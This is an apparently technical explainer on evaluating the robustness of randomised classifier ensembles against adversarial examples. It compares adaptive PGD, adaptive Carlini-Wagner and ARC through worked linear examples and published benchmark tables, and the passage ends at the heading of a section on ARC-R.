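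Neural networks have no fixed weight vectors, but the gradient of their average loss is a positively weighted sum of the members' gradients. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that an attacker who follows this gradient is trying to fool all the members at once, whether or not they are vulnerable in similar directions.

### When the gradients cancel

The same analysis underlies Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof that adaptive PGD is not consistent. They take two equally likely members with opposite weight vectors, w and −w, and the same positive bias b. The image is at the origin and has the label +1, so both members score it b and are correct. With an l2 budget of 2b/‖w‖, the attacker can lower the second member's score to −b by moving the image the full distance along w, or lower the first member's score to −b by moving it the same distance along −w. No perturbation fools both, so the true robust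 accuracy is 50%.

At the origin the two scores are equal, so λ₁ = λ₂ and the average gradient, which is proportional to λ₁w − λ₂w, is zero. PGD therefore stays where it started, and the evaluator reports an accuracy of 100%.

The proof relies on the initial δ being zero or at right angles to w, where the attack gets stuck. A random start will almost never meet that condition. With averaged losses, following the gradient from any other starting point leads towards fooling one of the members, so a random start solves the problem in this example. It does not help with averaged logits, because the two members' scores always add up to 2b, so their average is constant and its gradient is zero everywhere.

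Exact cancellation is unlikely in a neural network, but partial cancellation may be common when training pushes the members' gradients apart. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that training methods such as GAL and TRS could raise an ensemble's apparent robustness in this way. Dissimilar gradients can make the members harder to fool together, which is a real benefit, but they also make the average gradient less useful to the attacker. Higher accuracy under adaptive PGD could come from either effect.

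### The two-member example

Adaptive PGD can fail even when the gradients do not cancel, as the pair of linear members from the previous section shows. If the image's label is −1, the members' scores are δ₁ − 0.8 and δ₂ − 0.8, and a member is wrong when its score is positive.

At the origin, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.31, so the gradient of the average loss is (0.155, 0.155), which points along the diagonal. With an l2 budget of 1.0 and steps of 0.25, the attack moves through (0.18, 0.18), (0.35, 0.35) and (0.53, 0.53) to (0.71, 0.71), where it reaches the edge of the budget. Each further step points straight outwards, so the projection returns the attack to the same point. That point fools neither member, although (0.9, 0) would have fooled one. With a budget of 1.2, the same path ends at (0.85, 0.85) and fools both.

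| l2 budget | Where the attack ends | Members fooled | Reported accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (0.71, 0.71) | none | 100% | 50% |
| 1.2 | (0.85, 0.85) | both | 0% | 0% |

The auxiliary classifier explains both results. With averaged logits, its boundary is the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.6, which is 1.13 from the image. A defender who averaged the two scores instead of drawing a member at random would therefore have 100% robust accuracy at budget 1.0. The evaluator correctly measured the robustness of that averaged defence but reported it as the robustness of the randomised ensemble.

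At other angles between the members' weak directions, adaptive PGD still moves halfway between them, and the shortest perturbation that fools both members lies in that direction. The attack is therefore optimal for this symmetric pair whenever a joint attack exists, but useless when the attacker can fool only one member. In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' test with two rotated linear members, it outperforms ARC at some angles.

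Unequal sampling probabilities produce a different error. If the defender draws member 1 with probability 0.9, the averaged-logits attack moves mostly towards member 1's boundary. At budget 1.0 it ends at (0.99, 0.11) and fools member 1, which is the best possible result at that budget. At budget 1.2 it ends at (1.19, 0.13) and still fools only member 1, so the reported accuracy is 10%, although a perturbation of (0.82, 0.82) is within the budget and would bring it to zero.

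Under an l-infinity budget, PGD moves both coordinates by the same amount and ends at (ε, ε), so it fools both members when ε is greater than 0.8. This pair is an easy case because the change that fools one member doesn't make the other harder to fool. Fooling two neural networks often requires opposite changes to the same colour value. The sign of the average gradient then matches that of the member with the larger weighted gradient, and changing the value by the full ε in that direction makes the other member harder to fool.

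### Why restarts can make the attack weaker

Evaluators often strengthen PGD by running it from several random starting points and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss. Against a single classifier, this normally lowers measured accuracy or leaves it unchanged. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag tried it on BAT ensembles of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, using averaged losses and the standard budgets of 128/255 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity.

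| Version of adaptive PGD | Accuracy, l2 | Accuracy, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.21% | 61.10% |
| One random start | 69.28% | 62.80% |
| Ten random restarts | 70.14% | 62.95% |

Accuracy went up under both norms, so the extra computation produced a weaker attack. With the same random seed, keeping the best of ten restarts guarantees an average loss at least as high as that of a single random start. The fault therefore lay in the quantity being maximised rather than in the optimiser. The increases are small, at most 1.85 points, and by themselves give little indication of how far the reported figures are from the true robustness. Their direction matters more. ARC later reduced the l-infinity ensemble's accuracy to 40.71%.

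The average loss and the number of fooled members can rank perturbations differently, which can mislead an evaluator who uses restarts. In the two-member example at budget 1.0, the average loss is 0.56 at (0.9, 0), where member 1 is wrong, and 0.65 at (0.71, 0.71), where both members are right. If a random start landed on (0.9, 0), adaptive PGD would climb to (0.71, 0.71) and no longer fool member 1. An evaluator who chose between the two points by their average loss would also keep (0.71, 0.71).

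How often this happens depends on how confident the members are, which doesn't affect the ensemble's accuracy. If both members' scores in the example were ten times larger, every label would stay the same, but the average loss would be 1.06 at (1, 0) and 0.33 at (0.71, 0.71). Most random starts would then lead the averaged-loss attack to a point that fools one member. From the origin, it would still follow the diagonal and fool neither. An attack on the averaged logits would move to the diagonal from any start.

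An evaluator can easily fix part of the problem by computing the ensemble's expected accuracy on every perturbation that the attack passes through and keeping the perturbation with the lowest value, whatever its loss. Additional restarts can then never raise the reported figure. The attack still follows the same gradient, though, so it may never come near a perturbation that fools the right members.

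Pinot and colleagues took precautions against a weak attack. They used three random starts, doubled the number of iterations from 100 to 200 without changing the result, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. An attack that maximises the wrong average can pass all three checks. More iterations bring it closer to the same misleading maximum, and a large enough budget lets it fool every member, as in the two-member example at budget 1.2.

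## Adaptive Carlini-Wagner: looking for the smallest l2 change

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, without a fixed limit on its size, while adaptive PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. When the budget is measured in l2, evaluators of randomised ensembles often run Carlini-Wagner as a check on adaptive PGD. The check is not fully independent, because the usual ways of adapting Carlini-Wagner to an ensemble average over the members, as adaptive PGD does.

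### The attack on a single network

Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to break defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's logits so large that the softmax gradients round to zero. The attack avoids this problem by working with the logits directly. Its l2 version never failed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. When it aimed for the easiest wrong label, the average change had l2 length 0.17, about a third of the standard l2 budget.

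The attacker minimises the sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ), where h(u) = max( z_y(u) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(u), −κ )

The first term is the squared l2 length of the change. The second is a margin loss, based on how far the correct label's logit in z exceeds the highest logit among the other labels. The original attack targets one chosen wrong label, whereas the version Dbouk and Shanbhag use can succeed with any wrong label.

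The confidence setting κ determines how far past the decision boundary the attacker tries to go. At κ = 0, the misclassification loss falls to zero at the boundary and stays there, so going further only makes the change larger. With a larger κ, the loss keeps falling until the wrong label's score leads by κ. Both pairs of researchers set κ to 0.

The altered picture also has to be valid, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step works badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner preferred for its speed. They therefore changed the variable:

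x + δ = ½(tanh(θ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any θ gives a valid picture, and the optimiser can adjust θ freely.

The constant c sets the weight of the margin relative to the length of the change. If c is too small, the objective is lowest on the correct side of the boundary, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimiser follows whichever route lowers the margin fastest and ends up with a longer change than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the shortest change that worked. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c gave a change within 5% of the best length for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

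Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven loss functions, and cross-entropy did worst. Losses based on softmax outputs can have a tiny gradient near the original image and a much steeper one near the decision boundary. In that case, a loss weight c large enough to start the attack is far too large near the boundary.

### From a smallest change to a fixed budget

For a single classifier, the length of the smallest change that fools it on a picture determines whether it can be fooled at each budget. If that length is 0.6, the classifier is safe on that picture at budget 0.5 but not at 0.7. One run over the test pictures therefore gives a whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

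To compare the two attacks at a given budget ε, Dbouk and Shanbhag shorten any change that is too long:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖)

The shortened change still gives a valid picture, because the result lies on the straight line between two valid pictures. The original evaluation of BAT used a stricter rule, discarding any change longer than the budget and restoring the clean picture.

Shortening or discarding an over-budget change does not weaken an exact attack on a single classifier. Such an attack finds the smallest change that fools the classifier, so if that change exceeds the budget, no change within the budget can fool it.

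The smallest change that fools an ensemble depends on which group of members it must fool. In the two-member example, these changes have lengths of 0.8 and 1.13, and an attack that returns only the longer one misses the errors possible at budgets between the two.

### Four versions for an ensemble

Dbouk and Shanbhag define four ways to use the attack on a randomised ensemble:

- **C&W** draws a member at random and attacks it alone.
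- **C&W-1** always attacks the first member, as PGD-1 does.
- **AC&W** replaces h with its average over the members, Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ(x + δ).
- **AC&W-L** averages the members' logits first and computes one margin cost from the result.

Unlike averaged cross-entropy, the averaged margin loss at κ = 0 does not reward the attacker for making a fooled member more wrong, because that member already contributes zero. Against a BAT ensemble, the attack can then concentrate on the robust first member.

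If every member gives the correct label the highest logit, so does the average of their logits. A change that makes the averaged classifier wrong must therefore fool at least one member, though there is no guarantee which one. If the change is then shortened to fit the budget, it may no longer fool any member.

The 2022 experiments used these attacks only under an l2 budget. Carlini and Wagner also designed an l-infinity version, but it needs a different penalty. The plain l-infinity norm penalises only the largest change to any colour value, so the optimiser tends to shrink that change while another grows to replace it.

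### Why the averaged margin cost requires every member to be fooled

The next result is a derivation from the formula, not a finding that Dbouk and Shanbhag report. At κ = 0, each member's cost hᵢ is zero if the member is wrong or exactly on its boundary, and positive if it is right. The sampling probabilities αᵢ are all positive. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only when every term is zero, so

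Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ(x + δ) = 0 only if δ takes every member to its boundary or beyond.

As c grows, the attack therefore searches for the smallest change that fools the whole ensemble. This is the wrong objective if the attacker can fool only some members within the budget. A positive κ loosens the requirement that every member be fooled, because a confidently wrong member contributes a negative loss, which can offset another member's positive loss. The average loss can then reach zero while some members are still right.

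For the pair of linear members from the earlier sections, the minimum can be worked out by hand. Member i's margin is 0.8 − δᵢ, and the defender draws each member half the time, so the attacker minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + (c/2) · max(0.8 − δ₁, 0) + (c/2) · max(0.8 − δ₂, 0)

The objective can be minimised separately in each coordinate, and each minimum is at c/4 or 0.8, whichever is smaller. The attack ends at (0.25, 0.25) with c = 1, at (0.5, 0.5) with c = 2, and at (0.8, 0.8) from c = 3.2 upwards. No value of c leads to a point such as (0.9, 0), which fools one member.

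The point (0.8, 0.8) lies exactly on both boundaries, so the attacker has to go slightly past it, which takes a change of length about 1.13. A budget of 1.2 allows this change, and the evaluator correctly reports an accuracy of 0%. At a budget of 1.0, projection shortens the change to (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither member, so the evaluator reports 100% although the true accuracy is 50%. Discarding the change instead of projecting it would give the same wrong answer.

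| Version of the attack | Change found, before projection | Accuracy at budget 1.0 | Accuracy at budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged margin cost | just past (0.8, 0.8) | 100% | 0% |
| Averaged logits | just past (0.8, 0.8) | 100% | 0% |
| One member alone | just past (0.8, 0) or (0, 0.8) | 50% | 50% |
| True robust accuracy | – | 50% | 0% |

In this example, attacking one member gives the correct accuracy only at the smaller budget, and the averaged versions give it only at the larger one. An evaluator who ran both kinds of attack and kept the lower accuracy for each picture would get the correct result at both budgets.

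Projection is so damaging here because the smallest change that fools the members jointly only just reaches each boundary. If the members are linear, shortening that change by any amount restores the correct answer of every member whose boundary it only touches. A member can stay fooled only if the original change moves the input past its boundary.

The error can grow with the size of the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble has eight equally likely members whose weak directions are at right angles to each other, and each member's boundary is 0.8 from the input. Fooling all eight takes a change of length 2.26. With a budget of 2.0, an attacker can fool six, so the true accuracy is 25%. The averaged attack spreads its change equally over all eight directions and fools none after the change is projected back to the budget, so the reported accuracy is 100%.

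Random starting points do not help in these examples. With linear members and two classes, the length term and the averaged margin term are both convex in δ, so for each c a converged optimiser reaches the same single minimum from any start. For the pair with opposite weight vectors from the previous section, that minimum is the unchanged picture for every c, because between the two boundaries any reduction in one member's margin increases the other's by the same amount, and beyond either boundary the averaged margin term rises. A random start lets adaptive PGD on averaged losses succeed on this pair but does not help adaptive Carlini-Wagner, so adaptive Carlini-Wagner is not consistent either.

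If the ensemble is small, the attacker can fix this by running the attack separately on each possible group of members, using the margin loss averaged over that group alone as the objective. Two members require three runs, one for each member and one for the pair. In the two-member example, keeping the best result within the budget gives the exact answer.

### What the search counts as success

The search over c needs a rule for deciding whether a run has succeeded, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the loss function. A run against a single classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but for an ensemble success could mean fooling at least one member, all of them, or the averaged classifier.

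Suppose the defender draws member 1 with probability 0.9 and member 2 with probability 0.1. The two coordinates of the minimum are now 0.45c and 0.05c, each capped at 0.8. As c rises, the attack reaches member 1's boundary first, at about c = 1.8, where the change is (0.8, 0.09). If fooling either member counts as success, the search settles just past there, and the evaluator correctly reports 10% at budget 1.0. If success requires fooling both, the search continues until c = 16 and returns (0.8, 0.8). Projection then undoes the attack on both members, and the evaluator reports 100%. At budget 1.2, requiring both gives the correct figure of 0%, while accepting either gives 10%.

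Dbouk and Shanbhag's appendix specifies the two averaged costs but not the success rule. The description accompanying their released code mentions adaptive PGD and ARC but no Carlini-Wagner evaluation, so it does not give the rule either. The derivation above describes what the averaged margin cost is meant to find. An implementation could do better by saving a change that fools only one member along the way, so anyone reproducing the 2022 figures would need to know the rule.

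### Whether 50 iterations are enough

Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the attack through Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks. They used the library's documented defaults of nine search steps, an initial c of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.01 and κ = 0, but changed the number of iterations per search step to 50.

| Setting | Search steps | Iterations per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
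| Foolbox defaults | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Original BAT evaluation | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| Dbouk and Shanbhag | 9 | 50 | 450 |

These totals are upper limits where the software stops a run early. Carlini and Wagner considered their own 10,000 iterations more than necessary, since Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Even 1,000 iterations is twenty times as many as Dbouk and Shanbhag allowed. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) also describes the attack as needing too many iterations for use in adversarial training.

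Fifty iterations are enough to move the picture the required distance. Adam's first step changes each θ by about the learning rate, which moves a mid-grey colour value by about 0.005. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture were mid-grey, that step would have an l2 length of about 0.28, more than half the standard budget. Shortening the change afterwards is harder, and 50 iterations may not be enough for that. If the smallest successful change has length 0.48 but the attack stops at 0.55, projecting its change back to 0.50 can restore the correct label, in which case the evaluator counts a vulnerable picture as safe.

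The low iteration limit is a reason to treat the 2022 Carlini-Wagner figures as loose upper bounds on accuracy under attack, even for the versions that attack one member. An evaluator could test this by repeating the attack with 1,000 iterations to see whether accuracy falls. Even if it doesn't, the averaged versions may have converged on the wrong target.

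## ARC: attacking the members one at a time

ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) follows the gradient of one member at each step instead of averaging over all of them. It then computes the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble to decide whether to keep the step. Dbouk and Shanbhag published two versions in 2022. The first makes one pass over linear members in a two-class problem, and they proved that it is consistent in that setting. The second repeats a similar pass many times against neural networks, and it reduced the accuracy of BAT ensembles far below the level adaptive PGD reached.

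### One pass over linear members

The linear version takes the members, their sampling probabilities, an image x with label y, and a budget ε in some norm. It works as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 and record the ensemble's expected accuracy v.
2. Sort the members by sampling probability, highest first.
3. For the next member, compute the distance ζ from the image to its decision boundary and the direction g of the shortest route there.
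4. Choose a weight β for that direction.
5. Add βg to the current δ and rescale the sum to length ε. This gives the candidate δ̂ = ε (δ + βg) / ‖δ + βg‖.
6. Compute the expected accuracy at x + δ̂. If it is no higher than v, replace δ with δ̂ and update v. Otherwise keep the old δ.
7. Go back to step 3 until every member has had its turn.

If the members have equal probabilities, ARC can attack them in any order. Dbouk and Shanbhag later randomised the order in ARC-R, and the lattice climber attack goes further by attacking growing pools of members.

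The distance and direction in step 3 depend on the norm. For a member with score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b and a budget in the lp norm, they are

ζ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q and g = −y · |w|^(q−1) · sign(w) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

with the powers and signs applied to each entry of w separately. The two usual norms give simpler forms:

l2: ζ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ and g = −y w / ‖w‖₂

l-infinity: ζ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ and g = −y sign(w)

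Suppose a member has the weights (3, 4) and gives a score of 2 to an image with label +1. Under l2, the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away, in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Under l-infinity, it is 2/7, or about 0.29, away in the direction (−1, −1), because the attacker can change both values by the full amount.

### What the weight β guarantees

The weight β has to be large enough for the candidate to fool the current member even if the existing δ points the wrong way. Let s(δ) = −y⟨w, δ⟩ / ‖w‖_q be the progress that δ makes towards the member's boundary. The member gives the wrong label when s(δ) is greater than ζ, and the direction g makes one unit of progress per unit of length. In this notation, ARC uses

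β = ε / (ε − ζ) · |ζ − s(δ)| + ρ

The constant ρ is a small positive margin that takes the candidate past the boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag set it to 0.05ε.

The formula comes from a worst-case estimate of the rescaling. Before rescaling, δ + βg makes progress s(δ) + β. Since δ has length ε and g has length one, their sum is at most ε + β long, so rescaling multiplies the progress by at least ε / (ε + β). The candidate is therefore certain to fool the member if

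ε (s(δ) + β) / (ε + β) > ζ

and solving for β gives the formula without the margin. The absolute value matters only when δ already fools the member. It keeps β positive, and the candidate then fools that member too.

ARC sets β = ε instead of using the formula in two cases. The first is when it attacks the first member, because δ is still zero and any positive β leads to the same candidate, εg. The second is when a member's boundary lies at or beyond the edge of the budget, because no allowed perturbation can fool that member and the formula would divide by zero or a negative number.

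In conference slides, Dbouk and Shanbhag describe β as the smallest positive weight with which the candidate can fool the member, but the formula often gives a larger value. It assumes that the sum of δ and βg has length ε + β, which under l2 is true only if the two point the same way. Otherwise the sum is shorter, so rescaling shrinks it less and a smaller β would be enough. The factor ε / (ε − ζ) makes this worse for members whose boundary is near the edge of the budget. It equals 2 for a boundary halfway to the edge and 20 for one at 95% of the budget, where little of the earlier perturbation survives in the candidate.

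Under l-infinity, the estimate is usually exact. The sum has length ε + β if δ has its full size and the same sign as g at even one colour value, and two networks will nearly always agree on at least one of the 3,072 values.

### Why the linear version is consistent

According to the consistency theorem, if every member classifies the original image correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds such a perturbation. The proof has three steps.

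The expected accuracy never rises during the pass, because ARC rejects any candidate that would raise it, so a single successful candidate is enough.

Second, suppose some allowed perturbation fools member m. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of length at most ε can change a linear score by at most ε‖w‖_q. Member m's boundary therefore lies less than ε from the image, so the formula for β applies.

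Third, when ARC reaches member m, the accuracy may already have fallen, in which case there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, the choice of β ensures that the candidate fools member m, so the accuracy drops from 1 to at most 1 − α_m and ARC keeps the candidate.

The argument holds for every lp norm with p of at least 1 and does not depend on the order of the members. The order provides a further guarantee that the theorem does not state. ARC starts with the highest sampling probability, so the first member it fools is the most probable one within reach, and its final error is at least that member's probability. It therefore does at least as well as an attacker who targets only the best single linear member. For the pair of members with opposite weight vectors, where the averaged gradient was zero, ARC fools one of them with its first candidate and correctly reports 50%.

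### The two-member example

In the running example, the boundaries of both members are 0.8 from the image, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each member has a probability of one half. The margin ρ is 0.05ε. At an l2 budget of 1.0, ARC's first candidate is (1, 0), which fools member 1 and lowers the accuracy to 50%. For member 2, the current perturbation has made no progress, so

β = 1.0 / 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.05 = 4.05

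Rescaling the sum (1, 4.05) to length 1.0 gives about (0.24, 0.97), which fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1. The accuracy is still 50%, so ARC accepts the swap and correctly reports 50%.

At a budget of 1.2, the same swap gives the wrong answer.

| l2 budget | First candidate | β for member 2 | Second candidate | Reported accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (1, 0) | 4.05 | (0.24, 0.97) | 50% | 50% |
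| 1.2 | (1.2, 0) | 2.46 | (0.53, 1.08) | 50% | 0% |
| 1.4 | (1.4, 0) | 1.94 | (0.82, 1.13) | 0% | 0% |

A perturbation such as (0.82, 0.82) would have fooled both members at budget 1.2, but ARC turned too far towards member 2. Any β between 1.07 and 1.34 would have produced a candidate that fools both, but the formula gave 2.46. Removing the margin (ρ = 0) would only have lowered β to 2.4. The smallest sufficient weight plus the same margin would have given a second candidate of about (0.87, 0.82), which fools both. For two linear members under an l2 budget, the smallest sufficient weight finds a joint perturbation whenever one exists, provided the margin is small enough, because the candidate turns away from member 1's direction only as far as member 2 requires. In this example, the single-pass version uses a larger weight and misses the joint attack at every budget between 1.13 and about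 1.39.

ARC takes a different path when the probabilities are unequal, but it still overestimates the accuracy. If the defender draws member 1 with probability 0.9, the second candidate at budget 1.2 would raise the accuracy from 10% to 90%, so ARC rejects it. It stays at (1.2, 0) and reports 10%, when the true figure is again 0%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found the same weakness by testing ARC on two linear members in the plane. ARC can miss a joint perturbation when the members are moderately aligned and the region where both are vulnerable is very small. The angles at which this happens follow from the formula for β. The table compares the single-pass version of ARC with adaptive PGD started at the image, with both boundaries fixed at 0.8 and the l2 budget at 1.2.

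| Angle between weak directions | True robust accuracy | Adaptive PGD | ARC, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 79° | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| about 79° to 96° | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| above about 96° | 50% | 100% | 50% |

ARC and adaptive PGD fail at different angles, so the lower of their two accuracies would be correct at every angle. ARC's failures are also milder here, because it always fools at least one of the two members, while adaptive PGD sometimes fools neither.

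The shortfall can be larger with more members. For the earlier ensemble of eight equally likely members at right angles to each other, with boundaries 0.8 away and an l2 budget of 2.0, the best perturbation fools six members and leaves 25% accuracy. ARC fools members 1, 2 and 3 with its first three candidates. Its fourth candidate gains member 4 but loses member 2, and its fifth gains member 5 but loses member 3. The remaining three candidates would each fool only two members, so ARC rejects them and reports 62.5% accuracy. Adding a member shrinks all the earlier changes, and with a cautious β it shrinks them more than necessary. ARC is consistent in all these cases, since it fools at least one member whenever it can, but consistency does not guarantee that its perturbation is the best or even maximal.

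### The version for neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so no exact formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary. The second version of ARC therefore uses linear approximations and takes many small steps. In each of K rounds, it goes through all the members in order of sampling probability.

A round starts with a local perturbation δ_l of zero, which ARC builds up on top of the overall perturbation δ. For each member, ARC moves to the point x + δ + δ_l and finds the label m that the member gives there. For every other label j, it computes the lead of m over j, which is the difference between their logits, and the gradient of that lead. If the network were linear, the boundary with label j would lie at a distance of

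ζⱼ = (lead of m over j) / ‖gradient of that lead‖_q

ARC selects the label with the smallest ζⱼ and computes g from that label's gradient with the same formula as before. The label with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if a label trails the top logit by 2 and the gradient of that gap has length 1, its boundary is 2 away. If another label trails by 3 but the gradient of its gap has length 3, its boundary is only 1 away.

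The rest resembles the linear version, with a step size η in place of ε. ARC calculates β, adds βg to δ_l and rescales the result to length η. It then projects δ + δ_l back into the budget and computes the ensemble's expected accuracy there. If the accuracy has not gone up, ARC keeps the new δ_l. At the end of the round, it applies the same test to the overall perturbation.

ARC needs to accept ties, meaning perturbations that leave the error unchanged, because its early steps often fool no member when each covers only part of the distance to a boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm does accept them, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ARC as keeping a perturbation only if it strictly increases the error. Under that stricter rule, with a step of a quarter of the budget, ARC would reject every step in the two-member example and stay at the original image, and the reported robustness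 would be 100%. Anyone who reimplements ARC from that description instead of the original algorithm listing could end up with a much weaker attack.

The acceptance test also compensates for a quirk in how ARC chooses a direction. ARC measures distances from the label that a member currently gives, whether or not that label is correct. Once a member is wrong, g points towards the nearest other label, which may be the correct one, and in a two-class problem always is. ARC rejects the step if it would raise the ensemble's accuracy.

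Dbouk and Shanbhag proved consistency only for the linear version. In a neural network, linear estimates of the distance and direction to a member's boundary can be wrong, so a candidate may fail to fool that member even when β is large. The algorithm as printed also weakens the guarantee for linear members. It measures ζ from a point that already includes δ_l, but the formula for β then subtracts the progress of δ_l a second time. If earlier steps in the round have moved towards a member's boundary, β can therefore be too small to cross it. Later rounds give ARC more chances to cross the boundary.

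### The step size

Dbouk and Shanbhag gave ARC the same number of iterations as adaptive PGD, and the same step size under l2. Under l-infinity, they set ARC's step size to the whole perturbation budget.

| Data and norm | Budget ε | PGD step | ARC step η | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, l2 | 128/255 | 32/255 | 32/255 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, l-infinity | 8/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 20 |
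| ImageNet, l2 | 128/255 | 32/255 | 32/255 | 50 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 50 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The commands Dbouk and Shanbhag published with their code use the same settings, with η equal to ε for l-infinity and ε/4 for l2.

Their paper says only that η = ε "yields best results" under l-infinity and does not explain why. One likely reason, judging from the algorithm, is that ARC uses the formula for β only when a member's estimated distance is less than η. If η is a quarter of the budget, ARC takes an ordinary step towards a boundary at half the budget and may need several rounds to cross it. With η equal to ε, ARC tries to cross in a single step any boundary that appears to be within the budget.

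The other likely reason is that the two norms limit the perturbation differently. Under l-infinity, projection clips each colour value separately. A value already changed by +ε stays there if the next full step would raise it, and only returns to its original value if the step would lower it. A large step therefore leaves much of the earlier perturbation in place. Under l2, projection shrinks every change by the same factor, so a large step against one member weakens the perturbation that fooled the others.

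In the two-member example, under an l-infinity budget of 0.9 with η = 0.9, ARC's first round ends at (0.11, 0.9), which fools only member 2. In the second round, ARC adds 0.9 to the first coordinate, clips the result to (0.9, 0.9) and fools both members. But under an l2 budget of 1.2 with η = 1.2, the projection keeps undoing earlier progress. ARC ends up alternating between about (0.68, 0.99) and (1.12, 0.43), each of which fools one member, and it reports 50% however many rounds it runs.

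A smaller l2 step solves the problem. At a budget of 1.2 with η = 0.3, ARC moves along the diagonal for three rounds to (0.64, 0.64). In the fourth, it fools member 1 and then both members, at about (0.81, 0.88). At a budget of 1.0 with η = 0.25, it also follows the diagonal to (0.71, 0.71), where adaptive PGD got stuck. The next round begins with a step against member 1 alone, which reaches (0.80, 0.59) after projection and fools that member. ARC therefore gives the correct accuracy at both budgets. Its failure at budget 1.2 comes from the single pass and large l2 steps, so an evaluator should try several values of η before trusting an l2 figure.

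Large steps also have a drawback. ARC computes its gradients at x + δ + δ_l before projecting, so with η = ε that point can be up to twice the budget away from the image. Linear estimates made there may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour inside the budget. This is another reason to choose η by experiment, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did.

### Searching only the closest classes

To find the nearest boundary exactly, the attack must compute a gradient for every class and every member in each round. This is practical with ten classes but slow with 100 or 1,000. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore restrict the search to the G labels whose logits are closest to the current label's. These usually include the label with the nearest boundary, but a label outside the G can have a nearer boundary if its gradient is steep.

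This shortcut was tested on two BAT ensembles of ResNet-20 networks, one trained for each norm, with all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Classes searched (G) | Accuracy, l-infinity | Accuracy, l2 | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59% | 29.79% | 2.06 |
| 2 | 17.71% | 29.08% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 17.55% | 28.97% | 3.05 |
| 4 | 17.45% | 28.92% | 3.56 |
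| 10 | 17.32% | 28.88% | 6.44 |
| 50 | 17.32% | 28.88% | 26.46 |
| 99 | 17.32% | 28.88% | 49.91 |

Each additional class adds about half a minute. Searching four classes is 14 times faster than searching all 99 and raises the measured accuracy by only 0.04 points under l2 and 0.13 under l-infinity. Dbouk and Shanbhag used G = 4 for all their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results. Searching ten classes gives the same accuracy as the full search in about an eighth of the time, so an evaluator who wants the lowest figure has little reason to stop at four. The table covers just one training method, and an evaluator can check the shortcut on another ensemble only by running the full search on it.

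Even with the shortcut, ARC needs up to four gradient computations per member per round, compared with one for adaptive PGD, according to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. For two members and 20 rounds, that is up to 160 gradients instead of 40. Comparing the two attacks at equal iterations therefore lets ARC use more computation.

### ARC on a single network

With only one member, ARC has no set of members to average over or visit in order, but it still differs from PGD because it moves the input towards the nearest class boundary instead of raising cross-entropy. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran both attacks on the adversarially trained first members of their BAT ensembles.

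| Data | PGD, l2 | ARC, l2 | PGD, l-infinity | ARC, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 68.35% | 65.50% | 53.55% | 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.43% | 61.13% | 45.66% | 42.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.60% | 31.88% | 22.29% | 18.36% |
| ImageNet | 47.60% | 45.96% | 24.33% | 21.03% |

ARC is stronger in every case, by 1.3 to 2.9 points under l2 and by 3.3 to 4.5 points under l-infinity. Some of its advantage over adaptive PGD on ensembles may therefore come from its choice of direction and step size rather than from attacking the members one at a time. Comparisons of robustness between an ensemble and a single network should use ARC on both. Otherwise, on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, a BAT ensemble would be compared with a single-network figure of 45.66%, which ARC lowers to 42.36%.

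ARC is a strong attack for testing ensembles, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that generating training examples with it was counterproductive, and that adaptive PGD produced more robust ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag had observed the same thing when they designed BARRE, so they train its members with adaptive PGD.

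## ARC-R and the lattice climber attack: changing the order and fooling members together

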